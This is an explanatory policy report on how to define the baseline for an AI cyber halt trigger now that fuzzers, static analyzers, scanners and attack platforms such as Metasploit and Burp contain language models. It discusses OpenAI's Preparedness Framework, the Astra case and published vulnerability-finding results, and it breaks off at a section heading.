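# Setting the baseline for an AI cyber halt trigger when ordinary security tools contain language models

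## What a baseline does in a halt trigger

A halt trigger is a condition that parties agree on in advance. Once a model meets it, training or development of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, must stop. In cybersecurity, the condition concerns how well a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into attacks. Security staff and criminals have used automated tools for parts of that work for decades, so a model's score on a hacking test means little on its own. Whoever drafts the trigger has to compare the score with what people can already do using other tools and resources, which are called the baseline.

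Setting a baseline used to be fairly simple. It has become harder because many security tools now contain language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, so the categories "AI" and "existing tools" now overlap.

### The tools before language models

A fuzzer looks for flaws by repeatedly running a program on damaged input until it fails. The tester supplies a few valid files or messages, and often a short piece of code, called a harness, that feeds them to the part of the program under test. The fuzzer flips bits in these samples, cuts and splices them, and runs the program on every variant, sometimes thousands of times a second. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, also record which branches of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new branches to modify further. The result is a set of inputs that crash the program. The fuzzer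 doesn't need to understand what the program is for, which is why fuzzing takes few resources but can stall for days at a checksum that random changes almost never satisfy.

A static analyzer examines a program without running it. It uses the source code, or sometimes the compiled file, to map how data moves through the program, then checks that map against rules that people wrote. A typical rule follows data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, and warns if no step in between cleans the data. Because the analyzer can only approximate what the program would do in use, it warns about many paths that no attacker could take, and a person has to sort the real flaws from the rest.

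A vulnerability scanner sends probes to the machines on a network, works out from the replies which software and version each one runs, and looks these up in a database of published flaws. Some scanners also test websites by submitting standard attack strings to every form they reach. Scanners mostly find new instances of known flaws. They do poorly at finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, because the database has no entries for them.

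An attack-testing platform attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to show which attacks get through. Security people call this red-teaming. The platform holds a library of attack steps. With Metasploit, probably the best known, an operator picks a ready-made exploit, enters the target's address and runs it. Other platforms run scripted sequences, such as stealing a password and then using it to reach a second machine, and log which steps the defenders noticed. Before language models, people wrote everything in the library, and a person or a fixed script chose the order of the steps.

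Fuzzers, static analyzers and scanners find flaws. Exploiting a flaw is separate work, and usually harder. A crash shows only that a program mishandles some input, whereas an attacker needs an input that makes the program do a particular thing, such as run the attacker's commands. Finding that input can mean gaining control over a region of memory and getting around the protections in modern operating systems. In a browser, the attacker often needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, the sealed compartment where the browser runs untrusted code. Attack-testing platforms run exploits but traditionally did not create them. Turning a newly found flaw into a working exploit stayed largely manual, although the machines in the US Defense Department's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge automated it on a simplified operating system.

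A drafter has to decide whether the trigger counts finding flaws or exploiting them. Conventional tools (security tools running with no language model in them) are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so this choice alone can change the baseline a lot. Some tests already measure only one of these abilities. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's safety work on its model Astra, includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that starts from known flaws and measures whether a model can build exploits for them.

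### The comparison as a formula

Companies have built similar conditions into their own safety policies since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes these conditions as having an "if-then" structure. If a model shows a given capability, the developer must add safeguards, or restrict deployment or further development. The Forum lists heightened marginal risk as one of the features that make a risk suitable for this treatment. Marginal risk is heightened when the model does more than replace an equally effective existing tool, such as a search engine.

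Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to total risk, which includes everything attackers could do anyway. Nobody can measure it directly, so tests measure something nearer to hand. Uplift is the improvement in what an actor can do with a model over what the same actor can do with the baseline. The margin is how far above the baseline a model must score before the trigger fires. And since tools change, the baseline needs a reference date, the date whose tools make it up. The trigger then fires when

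*M* − *B*(*t*₀) ≥ *m*

where *M* is the model's score on a test, *B*(*t*₀) is the score of the baseline on the same test with the tools of the reference date *t*₀, and *m* is the margin.

A hypothetical test set holds 100 vulnerable programs, and solving one means producing a working exploit for it within a time limit that is the same for everyone. An operator with conventional tools solves 20, and the parties have set the margin at 25. A new model therefore fires the trigger if it solves at least 45.

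The trigger includes a margin because test scores vary from run to run and a halt is expensive. Few parties would accept a halt because a model solved 21 programs where the tools solved 20. The size of the margin, 25 programs, is a policy choice about how much added capability is tolerable. It is not derived from the test, and solving 25 more programs does not correspond to any known amount of harm.

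The baseline affects the result as much as the required 25-program margin does, although it looks like the more technical number. Each extra program that the baseline tools solve raises the score at which the trigger fires by one, so raising the baseline from 20 to 35 raises that score from 45 to 60. If the baseline is above 75, the trigger cannot fire, because even a perfect model would lead by less than 25. The situation may also be unsafe when the trigger does not fire. If the tools solve 60 programs and a new model solves 70, the model adds only 10, but attackers can now break 70 of the 100.

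The result also depends on whether testers run the model alone or alongside the conventional tools. Suppose a model working alone solves 30 programs, including only 5 of the 20 that the conventional tools solve. Its lead over the tools is 10, which is not enough to fire the trigger. An operator using the model and the tools together solves 45 (the original 20 plus 25 new ones), which is enough. Only the second test measures uplift as defined above, because a real attacker who acquires a model keeps the old tools.

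### The nearest real clause

No public framework contains a cyber trigger in quite this form. The closest is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (currently version 2, 15 April 2025), the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

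A "tool-augmented" model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, at all levels of severity and in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

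Compared with the formula, the clause has a rough equivalent of *M* but no *B* or *m*. It describes an ability in absolute terms, without a score, although the same framework uses the tools of 2021 as the comparison for one of its biological thresholds. The wording still implies a comparison. An attack strategy can only be "novel" relative to earlier ones, and the framework's general definition of Critical refers to a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Somebody has to decide what counts as precedent, and the clause gives no date for that comparison. The term "tool-augmented" does settle one question from the invented case, because it means that the model is tested together with its tools.

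OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed the line. It first runs automated tests with preset warning levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence, including expert testing if the group requests it, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Taken literally, the framework requires the halt to last only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which is a weaker requirement than having them in place, though other parts of the framework do require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

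Another provision explicitly addresses marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The provision applies only to safeguards and does not change the Critical threshold.

### The clause in use, and its announced rewrite

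In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not yet done so on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

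OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later. It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date or draft wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated the model Critical, according to the Astra post, in which it also declared the safeguards good enough for release.

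OpenAI did not invoke the halt instruction in any of these three posts. Because it announced the designation and the finding of adequate safeguards together, there was no publicly declared period in which the halt formally applied. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that addresses Californian and EU law, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Under that stricter practice, the halt would have begun on 7 August. The text of a trigger therefore has to state whether doubt is enough to fire it, because the first evidence will probably be inconclusive.

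OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the halt clause of April 2025 seems to stand unchanged. The *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the Preparedness Framework stays in use. It repeats the Critical cyber wording as its third and highest tier, but its table attaches no halt to that tier. OpenAI left out the word "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold in August and September 2026. The omission looks like shorthand, because the September post also explains the threshold as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

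The procedure around the clause has changed. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. It is unclear whether that framework is the same document as the promised rewrite. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release, and the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps govern how development may continue, but they do not give the cyber threshold the baseline it lacks.

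### Proposals for coordinated halts

Proposals for several developers or states to stop together face the same drafting problem as a single company's clause. Chinese and Western scientists signed one such proposal in Beijing in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, but it sets no baseline. The WannaCry worm of 2017 contained no AI, yet it spread from machine to machine without human direction and did very costly damage. An AI system that could only release a copy of such a worm would arguably cross the red line, even though it would add almost nothing to what attackers already had.

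In the most recent proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would centre on monitorability, roughly how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. Neither that report nor InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions a cyber condition. InfoCom also reports that the plan leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Treaty drafts from other groups may well differ.

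The OpenAI proposal uses human ability as its reference point, and the limits could shift as human ability advances. Its main measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures with one another, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A more basic obstacle for a cyber trigger is that a fuzzer does not predict text, so it has no perplexity figure to subtract as a baseline.

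## Language models inside fuzzers and static analyzers

An embedded model is a language model that works as a component of a security tool, either on the user's own machine or over a network. Fuzzers and static analyzers use these models differently. With a fuzzer, the model mostly does work that programmers used to do by hand before and after a run, and the fuzzer still finds the flaw by crashing the program. In many newer static analyzers, the model itself identifies the flaw, and older analysis techniques only prepare the code for it. A baseline that lists "fuzzers and static analyzers" could therefore include either a 2013 program that flips bits or a system that does much of what the trigger is meant to detect.

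### Before and after the fuzzer runs

Running a fuzzer takes little effort, but each new program requires hours of skilled work. Somebody has to learn how to call the program's functions correctly, write a harness that does so, get everything to compile, and go through the crashes afterwards.

A model can write the harness if it receives the function's declaration, the relevant data types and examples of code that calls the function. The first attempt often fails to compile. The surrounding software then sends the model the failed code and the compiler's error messages, and the model revises the harness. This repeats until the harness builds or the attempts run out. The same loop can repair a build that breaks for other reasons, such as a missing library.

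Models can also write sample input files that pass the checks where random changes usually fail, which gives the fuzzer a better place to start. After the run, a model can use each crash report and the code around the crash to classify the cause as a flaw in the program or a mistake in the harness. It can also group crashes that share a cause, since one flaw may produce thousands of them.

The fuzzing engine does all the executing. Its evidence is a crash that anyone can reproduce, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

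The longest public record comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has used to fuzz open-source projects since 2016. Google divides the work into five steps: draft a harness, fix the compilation errors, run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and trace the crashes to their causes, and fix the flaws. In 2023 a model handled the first two. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes an early trial that produced a harness for OpenSSL, an encryption library used for much of the internet's traffic. With this harness, the fuzzer found a known flaw in code that fuzzing had never covered before.

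By November 2024 the model could carry out four of the five steps, and Google (2024) reported 26 new flaws found through model-written or model-improved harnesses. One was an invalid memory access in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google believes OpenSSL's existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another was in cJSON, a small data-handling library, in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Each harness uses fixed settings and a fixed order of calls, so a second one for the same function can trigger different behaviour.

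The 26 flaws were equal to about a quarter of one percent of the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had reported by then. But the conventional set-up had missed them during hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing on the affected projects. The new harnesses also reached 370,000 lines of code, across 272 projects, that fuzzing had not reached before.

Google's project page for its harness-writing framework gives a slightly higher, undated count of 30 flaws. The newest models on the framework's support list, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so a fuzzer can gain from models well behind today's frontier. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's total at tens of thousands of bugs but gives no separate figure for model-written harnesses. On the fifth step, it reports that CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, now drafts patches for memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds in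 C and C++ projects. Google engineers review each patch for now.

A harness is a text file, so once a model has written one, a fuzzer can run it for years without the model. It would find the old OpenSSL flaw again on a machine with no access to any language model. A fuzzer running such harnesses still counts as a conventional tool because no model runs inside it, even though a model contributed to its results. A trigger that excludes embedded models from the baseline has to specify whether it also excludes the files those models wrote.

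A fuzzer's harness can matter more than its engine. FuzzingBrain, a bug-hunting project built on language models, reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them after checking harnesses that OSS-Fuzz already used. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that two old flaws surfaced when the project repaired broken harnesses. One was a low-severity, 25-year-old memory error in OpenSSL.

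*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's national computer-incident team, CERT Polska, describes the team's research prototype, fuzzlab, which runs almost the whole sequence without people. After the operator types one command, conventional analyzers examine every function in the project for warning signs, such as risky memory operations or frequent recent changes. Three statistical models, which are ensembles of decision trees and not language models, then rank the functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw. A language model can write harnesses for high-ranking functions that have none. One of four standard engines, among them AFL's successor AFL++, runs the harnesses for a fixed time. The language model then sorts the crashes and drafts a report for the software's developers. A campaign consists of ten such cycles, or fewer if they stop producing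 results.

The language model also rewrites any harness that soon stops reaching new code, using the coverage record and error logs. Late in a campaign, once random changes have stopped producing results, it generates inputs that fit a structured format. It also monitors the process for sudden drops in coverage or repeated build errors. But ordinary Python code controls when to call the model and when to end the campaign, and an operator can replace one language model with another without changing the rest of the system.

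Between 21 April and 12 May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded over 100,000 crashes, 696 of them distinct. CERT Polska counts 550 of these as real and 141 as false, and does not explain the other five. The language model itself sorts real crashes from false ones, so the false share, about a fifth, is partly the system's own estimate. A real crash is also not necessarily a security flaw. The best-supported results are two published flaws: one in Oracle's VirtualBox that could let a guest system break out of its virtual machine, and one in the web firewall ModSecurity that let a remote attacker halt the server. CERT Polska reports no campaigns with the language model switched off, so its figures don't show how much the model contributed.

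### Rules, filters and code reading

A static analyzer needs little preparation by comparison. A model can help it with missed flaws and with false alarms.

Rules in analyzers such as CodeQL and Semgrep have to list the functions that deliver untrusted data and the functions where that data could do damage, and these lists need additions for every new library. A model can draft the additions from the library's documentation, or draft a new rule from the description of a known flaw. A person can then test the draft on code with and without the flaw. The finished rule, like a finished harness, runs without the model.

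When a model works as a filter, the analyzer first runs its usual rules. For each warning, the model receives the flagged lines and the surrounding code and judges whether a check elsewhere makes the problem harmless. Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) describes several programs that work roughly this way. Cisco's ai-deep-sast passes Semgrep's warnings to a language model, which can be small enough to run on the user's machine. In deepsec, from the web-hosting company Vercel, 198 simple text patterns pick out places in the code, a model investigates each place, and another pass rechecks the results.

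According to Semgrep's comparison, the recheck in deepsec cuts false alarms by about 50 percent. That figure deserves very little weight, because Semgrep sells an analyzer itself and the figure comes from a summary it labels as LLM-generated, with no test set to support it. A filter can also discard real flaws, so a lower false-alarm rate is an improvement only if the number of real findings stays about the same.

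The false-positive rates of conventional analyzers are also uncertain. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites studies that put them anywhere from low single digits to over 40 percent, depending on the settings and the test code. Because the range is so wide, measuring the filter's effect requires running CodeQL or Semgrep on the same code with and without the model. For a baseline, someone other than the vendor would have to run this test and count the real flaws the filter discards.

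In the third arrangement, the model reads the code and an analyzer at most assists. Arm's open-source metis is a simple example. Rogers, who examined its source code but did not run it, writes in *Retrospective* that metis splits a codebase into indexed chunks, retrieves the chunks relevant to each file, and prompts a model to look for certain kinds of vulnerability. It then reports whatever the model returns, without filtering out false alarms.

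OpenAnt relies more on conventional analysis. Korda and Evron built it at the security company Knostic and released it in June 2026. They ran it on eight open-source projects.

| Stage | What does the work | Left over, all eight projects | Left over, OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the functions | Parser | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Keep those that outside input can reach | Conventional analysis | 2,281 | 390 |
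| Keep those that look exposed to attack | Model | 586 | 49 |
| Flag possible flaws | Model | 376 | 28 |
| Check each against an attacker with limited access | Model | 190 | 3 |
| Reproduce the flaw in a sealed test environment | Model writes the test, the environment runs it | 144 | 1 |

The exercise cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the conventional filtering, so the analyzer helps mainly by making the models affordable to run. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025.

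The 144 reproduced flaws are less impressive than they look. Two workflow-automation programs, Flowise and n8n, account for 113 of them, while OpenSSL yielded one at a cost of $443. A flaw counts as reproduced when a model-written test succeeds, whether or not the maintainers of the eight projects confirm it. The evaluation also doesn't compare OpenAnt with a conventional analyzer on the same code. It does show that a static analysis product can now produce a working demonstration of a flaw as well as report a suspicious line. If a trigger counts exploitation separately from discovery, OpenAnt would raise the baseline for both.

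### What the analyzers found in curl

Better evidence comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and his team check incoming reports and publish the flaws they confirm. Their conventional baseline was also unusually strict. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) lists five conventional code analyzers, including CodeQL and Coverity, plus OSS-Fuzz and the strictest compiler settings, and says the team fixed every warning they produced. Anything a new tool found in curl was therefore something those tools had not already reported.

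In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a list of more than 200 suspected problems, most of them found by a commercial analyzer called ZeroPath. The team merged about 50 fixes in response. Rogers and Stanislav Fort of the company AISLE sent more lists, and the total number of suspected problems passed 400 within weeks. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 ZeroPath, AISLE's system and an OpenAI product had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. Probably a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of security flaws), so about one fix in twenty concerned a published vulnerability, and the rest were ordinary bugs.

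The scans' accuracy depends on what counts as a correct finding. Rogers relays Stenberg's estimate that around 20 percent of ZeroPath's findings were false positives, which would make 80 percent correct. But only about a quarter of the entries on the first list led to fixes, because many of the others were too minor or the maintainers disagreed with them. The same analyzer's baseline score could therefore be more than three times as high if it counted all correct findings instead of only those that led to fixes.

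Stenberg attributes much of the gain to coverage. A conventional analyzer usually needs the program in a form that compiles, and curl compiles in countless variants for different systems and libraries. The model-based tools read all the source code, including parts that hardly any analyzer had examined, without building it. A team could have got some of this benefit by building more variants for the old tools, although Stenberg thinks covering them all is impossible.

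Other findings would have been hard to write a rule for. ZeroPath flagged code that contradicted its own comments, and mail-handling code that treated certain keywords as case-sensitive, which the standard forbids and which could have left a connection unencrypted. It also found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for over a decade. As of May 2026, however, Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only more examples of familiar mistakes.

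The security findings grew during 2026. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits AISLE with six of the 18 flaws fixed in one update, including the one from 2001. In a press release, AISLE (2026) claimed 18 of the 24 CVEs in the release of 14 October. Because the curl project assigns the CVEs, this claim is easier to trust than most vendors' figures. That release also fixed a flaw that curl rated as high severity, which is rare, but Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, doesn't say how it was found.

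These totals can't be used to rank the tools, because every scan removes flaws that a later one might have found. Anthropic's Mythos, which found one confirmed vulnerability in May, was at a disadvantage because it ran after several others. Still, there were more flaws to find. AISLE says that in August, after other AI systems had found nothing, it submitted 29 findings, of which 28 proved valid. In the same release, Stenberg praises the findings but adds that "a team of skilled humans" stands behind them, so the result reflects both the software and its operators.

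AISLE claims credit for finding all twelve flaws announced in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release, in a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Google's list of flaws found with model-written harnesses contains one OpenSSL entry. The effort behind the two figures surely differed, but the gap suggests that on a heavily fuzzed project, a model is more useful for reading code than for writing harnesses.

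Sources disagree somewhat about false alarms. Kilian and Ingram say that purely model-driven scanners often produce many and that fuzzing produces almost none, but they give no figures for either claim. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the AI-assisted reports that curl now receives "typically accurate and correct". They may both be right, since a report can describe a bug accurately but wrongly label it a vulnerability. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

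Those slides also show how quickly a baseline can change. In October 2025, curl had no AI analyzer among its routine automated checks. A year later, Stenberg listed AI analyzers alongside fuzzing and the other ordinary measures protecting the project. If a trigger had defined its baseline as "the tools a well-run open-source project uses", that baseline would have come to include AI analyzers during the year, even though the trigger's wording stayed the same.

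### How much the findings overlap

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that models that read code find different flaws than fuzzers do, not just the same ones faster, so a drafter may not be able to treat them as one kind of tool.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, ran a code-reading system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects and claims to have found 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 8 percent are kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. Most of the others never cause a crash. A typical example is a program that checks who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they asked. Outsiders cannot check the total, because NOVA's own pipeline validated the findings and Unit 42 has named no affected projects and published no CVEs.

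*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives a more careful comparison of two tools on a single target, V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google uses both tools on V8, and Groß works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws. Fuzzilli is a specialised fuzzer. Big Sleep is a language-model agent that reviews each day's code changes and writes test cases for the bugs it finds.

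From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Of these, 95 from Big Sleep and 178 from Fuzzilli were marked as vulnerabilities, but many of those were duplicates or needed no action. When Groß counted only the vulnerabilities that developers had fixed, Big Sleep had 45 and Fuzzilli had 37. He did not compare costs, because Google has tuned neither system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

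An estimate from the bug tracker put the overlap in vulnerabilities at 25 percent. Groß thinks this method misses matches, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 gave an estimate of about 60 percent. Either way, each tool finds many flaws that the other misses. A conventional fuzzer in the baseline is therefore a poor substitute for a code-reading model, and an attacker with both would do better than with either alone. The comparison covers one very heavily tested program, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary software.

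### Four degrees of dependence

These tools differ in how much would be left of them without the language model.

| Degree of dependence | If someone switches the model off | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model absent | Nothing changes | AFL in 2013; Fuzzilli; the analyzers curl used before September 2025 |
| Optional helper | The tool still finds flaws, but people do more of the preparation or sorting | OSS-Fuzz as a whole; ai-deep-sast |
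| Necessary component | The automated process stops, although a fuzzing engine is what detects the flaws | Google's harness-writing framework; fuzzlab |
| The part that does the finding | No findings remain | metis; deepsec; OpenAnt; ZeroPath; AISLE's system; NOVA; Big Sleep |

Some of these classifications depend on what counts as the tool. Models are optional for OSS-Fuzz as a whole, which found thousands of flaws before 2023 and would keep finding them if Google removed every model. But the framework that writes its new harnesses needs a model to produce anything.

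The prototype fuzzlab is a borderline case. Without a language model, it could still run its stored library of nearly 3,000 harnesses, but people would have to write harnesses for new projects and sort the crashes, which is the work CERT Polska built the system to avoid.

OpenAnt is less conventional than it looks, because its ordinary program analysis only narrows the code to a list of 2,281 functions that outside input can reach. That step removes 96 percent of the functions but does not indicate whether any of the rest contains a flaw. The text patterns in deepsec produce a similar list of places to look. Without its model, ai-deep-sast loses less, because a person can still read Semgrep's warnings. ZeroPath and AISLE sell closed products, so their placement is inferred from what they find, such as code that violates a protocol standard.

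A single product can also cover several degrees. The open-source program raptor, which appears in Semgrep's comparison, combines Semgrep, CodeQL and AFL++ with a language model, and its findings can start from a fixed rule or from the model. If a baseline named raptor, the trigger would also need to record the version, the model and which functions the testers had switched on.

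## Language models inside scanners and attack-testing platforms

Unlike fuzzers and static analyzers, which work on a copy of a program, scanners and attack-testing platforms work on live systems, where each reply from the target affects what the tester should try next. Fixed rules or a person used to make that choice, but a language model can now make it. In most widely used products, the model is still an optional extra, and several leave the user to supply one.

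### Checks, replies and logins

Nuclei, an open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, keeps each check in a short text file called a template, which specifies a request to send and the reply that would indicate a flaw. Nuclei can't detect a newly published flaw until somebody writes a template for it. Chaddha's *From CVE to Template* gives this delay as the reason ProjectDiscovery tried to automate the writing with AI.

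The first public attempt to draft Nuclei templates with AI seems to have been a browser extension. Ecosyste.ms' *Nuclei AI*, an entry in an index of code repositories, dates it to May 2023. ProjectDiscovery now offers AI drafting in its online editor, according to its *Introduction to Nuclei Templates*. The scanner itself can also turn a one-sentence request into a template and run it immediately, according to Mintlify's copy of the Nuclei documentation, but only if the user asks for this and has access to ProjectDiscovery's online service.

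A finished Nuclei template runs without a language model, as do the model-written harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. A baseline of "Nuclei without AI" therefore has to cover the template library as well as the program.

Models can also help a scanner reach more of a website and interpret what it finds there. Burp Suite, a website-testing toolkit from the British company PortSwigger, uses them for both. PortSwigger's *AI features (Burp AI)* (2026) describes a function that generates the login sequence for a scan. A scanner that fails to log in can't test the pages behind the login, so this function can increase the number of flaws found even if the scanner's checks stay the same.

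Another Burp function checks for broken access control, a flaw that lets one user open pages or data meant for another. A scanner can notice that two accounts receive the same page, but it can't easily tell whether both should, so Burp uses a model to filter out the harmless cases. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, argues that AI agents do well when a test has an unmistakable result, such as a crash, but worse on authorization flaws, because judging those requires knowing what the business intended. The filter may therefore make mistakes, and PortSwigger gives no error rate for it.

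Burp's Explore Issue function matters more for a halt trigger. The user picks a problem the scanner has reported, and a model tries to exploit it and looks for further ways to attack. If a trigger measures exploitation, Burp's scanner can now raise the baseline, which it would barely have affected in 2024.

ZAP, a free web scanner, has been more cautious. In August 2026, it announced an add-on that connects the scanner to a language model the user chooses, either a commercial service or a model on the user's own computer (ZAP, 2026). Without the add-on, ZAP works exactly as before. Tenable, a commercial vendor, instead lets a customer's own model connect to its tools to search past findings and launch new scans.

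### Old tools behind a connector

Tenable's connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a language model request actions from other programs. A connector is the software that receives these requests and passes them to a tool. In the sequence described in Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026), the user describes a task in ordinary language, the model picks a tool, and the connector runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output and either requests another action or reports back.

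Kali Linux is a free operating system for security testers that packages hundreds of existing tools. Version 2025.3, released on 23 September 2025 according to the project's release history, added a general connector to the software collection (Kali Linux, 2025). Users have to install the connector themselves. The 2026 guide demonstrates it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a request to scan a public practice server. The connector checks which tools are present and runs one ordinary scan, which a person could have started with a one-line command.

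That demonstration shows convenience but no new ability to attack. Whether such a set-up can do more depends on how well the model plans, and a user can change the model without changing anything on the Kali machine. In a follow-up guide, Kali Linux (2026) replaced the online model with one that runs locally and offline, so no AI company can withdraw or upgrade that combination.

Rapid7 released the official connector for Metasploit, its exploit collection, in two steps. The first version, in May 2026, could only search the collection and read stored results. *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) announced the second version on 30 July, with 16 functions, including four that can run exploits or act on systems already under the tester's control. Rapid7 leaves those four off by default, and Metasploit's documentation says the operator must enable them explicitly.

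Turning on the four functions lets the model carry out the attack, rather than only advise a person who runs every exploit. A baseline that lists "Metasploit 6.5 with its connector" could mean either configuration. Help Net Security's *Kali Linux 2026.1 ships BackTrack mode, eight new tools* (2026) lists a separate Metasploit connector that Kali added in March, before Rapid7 released its own, so the release date is also a poor guide to when the combination became available.

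PortSwigger built the planning model into Burp AT, which accepts a goal and then chooses among Burp's tools step by step. *Introducing Burp AT* (Hutchings, 2026) announced the public beta on 27 July. *Professional / Community 2026.7* (PortSwigger, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At the most permissive level, the agent asks for approval only before a few high-impact actions. The agent can split a task into parallel parts, and it records each vulnerability with the requests and replies that revealed it, so a person can repeat the test.

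PortSwigger says Burp AT produces "consistent, repeatable results" because Burp's tools behave the same way every time. But its language model chooses which tools to use and in what order, and it may choose differently on the next run. PortSwigger also says that Burp AT can't affect a website beyond what Burp's tools could already do. This is plausible for individual requests, but an attack is a sequence of requests, and choosing a good sequence used to require a skilled tester.

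The published evidence for Burp AT is thin so far. Hutchings reports that a professional tester gave it 66,000 lines of compressed website code during a four-day job, and that it helped find a critical vulnerability that would otherwise have gone untested for at least another year. The vendor selected this one success, and there is no count of failures.

NodeZero, an automated attack-testing platform, also has a connector, which lets a customer's own language model query test results, rank the risks and start new tests, as *NodeZero MCP Server* explains. XBOW depends on models far more heavily, because it sells AI agents that test web applications on their own. On the scale of dependence from the previous section, XBOW is a product in which the model finds the vulnerabilities. In the other products below, the model is an optional helper.

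| Product | Arrival of AI | Default state | How to do without it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite Professional | Early 2025; Burp AT in July 2026 | Idle until the user starts it | One setting turns off all AI functions | PortSwigger chooses among OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Nuclei | Browser extension in May 2023 | Idle until the user requests a template | Use existing templates, some of which a model may have drafted | The one behind ProjectDiscovery's online service |
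| Metasploit | Official connector in May 2026 | Connector idle; the four functions that act on targets are off | Leave the connector off | The user's choice |
| Kali Linux | Connector in September 2025 | Absent until the user installs it | Don't install it | The user's choice, including local models |
| ZAP | General add-on in August 2026 | Absent until the user installs it | Don't install it | The user's choice, including local models |
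| XBOW | Built around models | On | Not possible without losing the product | XBOW chooses and sometimes mixes several |

The date for Burp is approximate because PortSwigger's *Welcome to the next generation of Burp Suite* places the first AI functions in version 2025.2, but PortSwigger announced the launch on 31 March 2025. Testers can still run the conventional version of every tool except XBOW, which makes a conventional baseline practical, although vendors could change their defaults in any later release.

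### AI companies as security vendors

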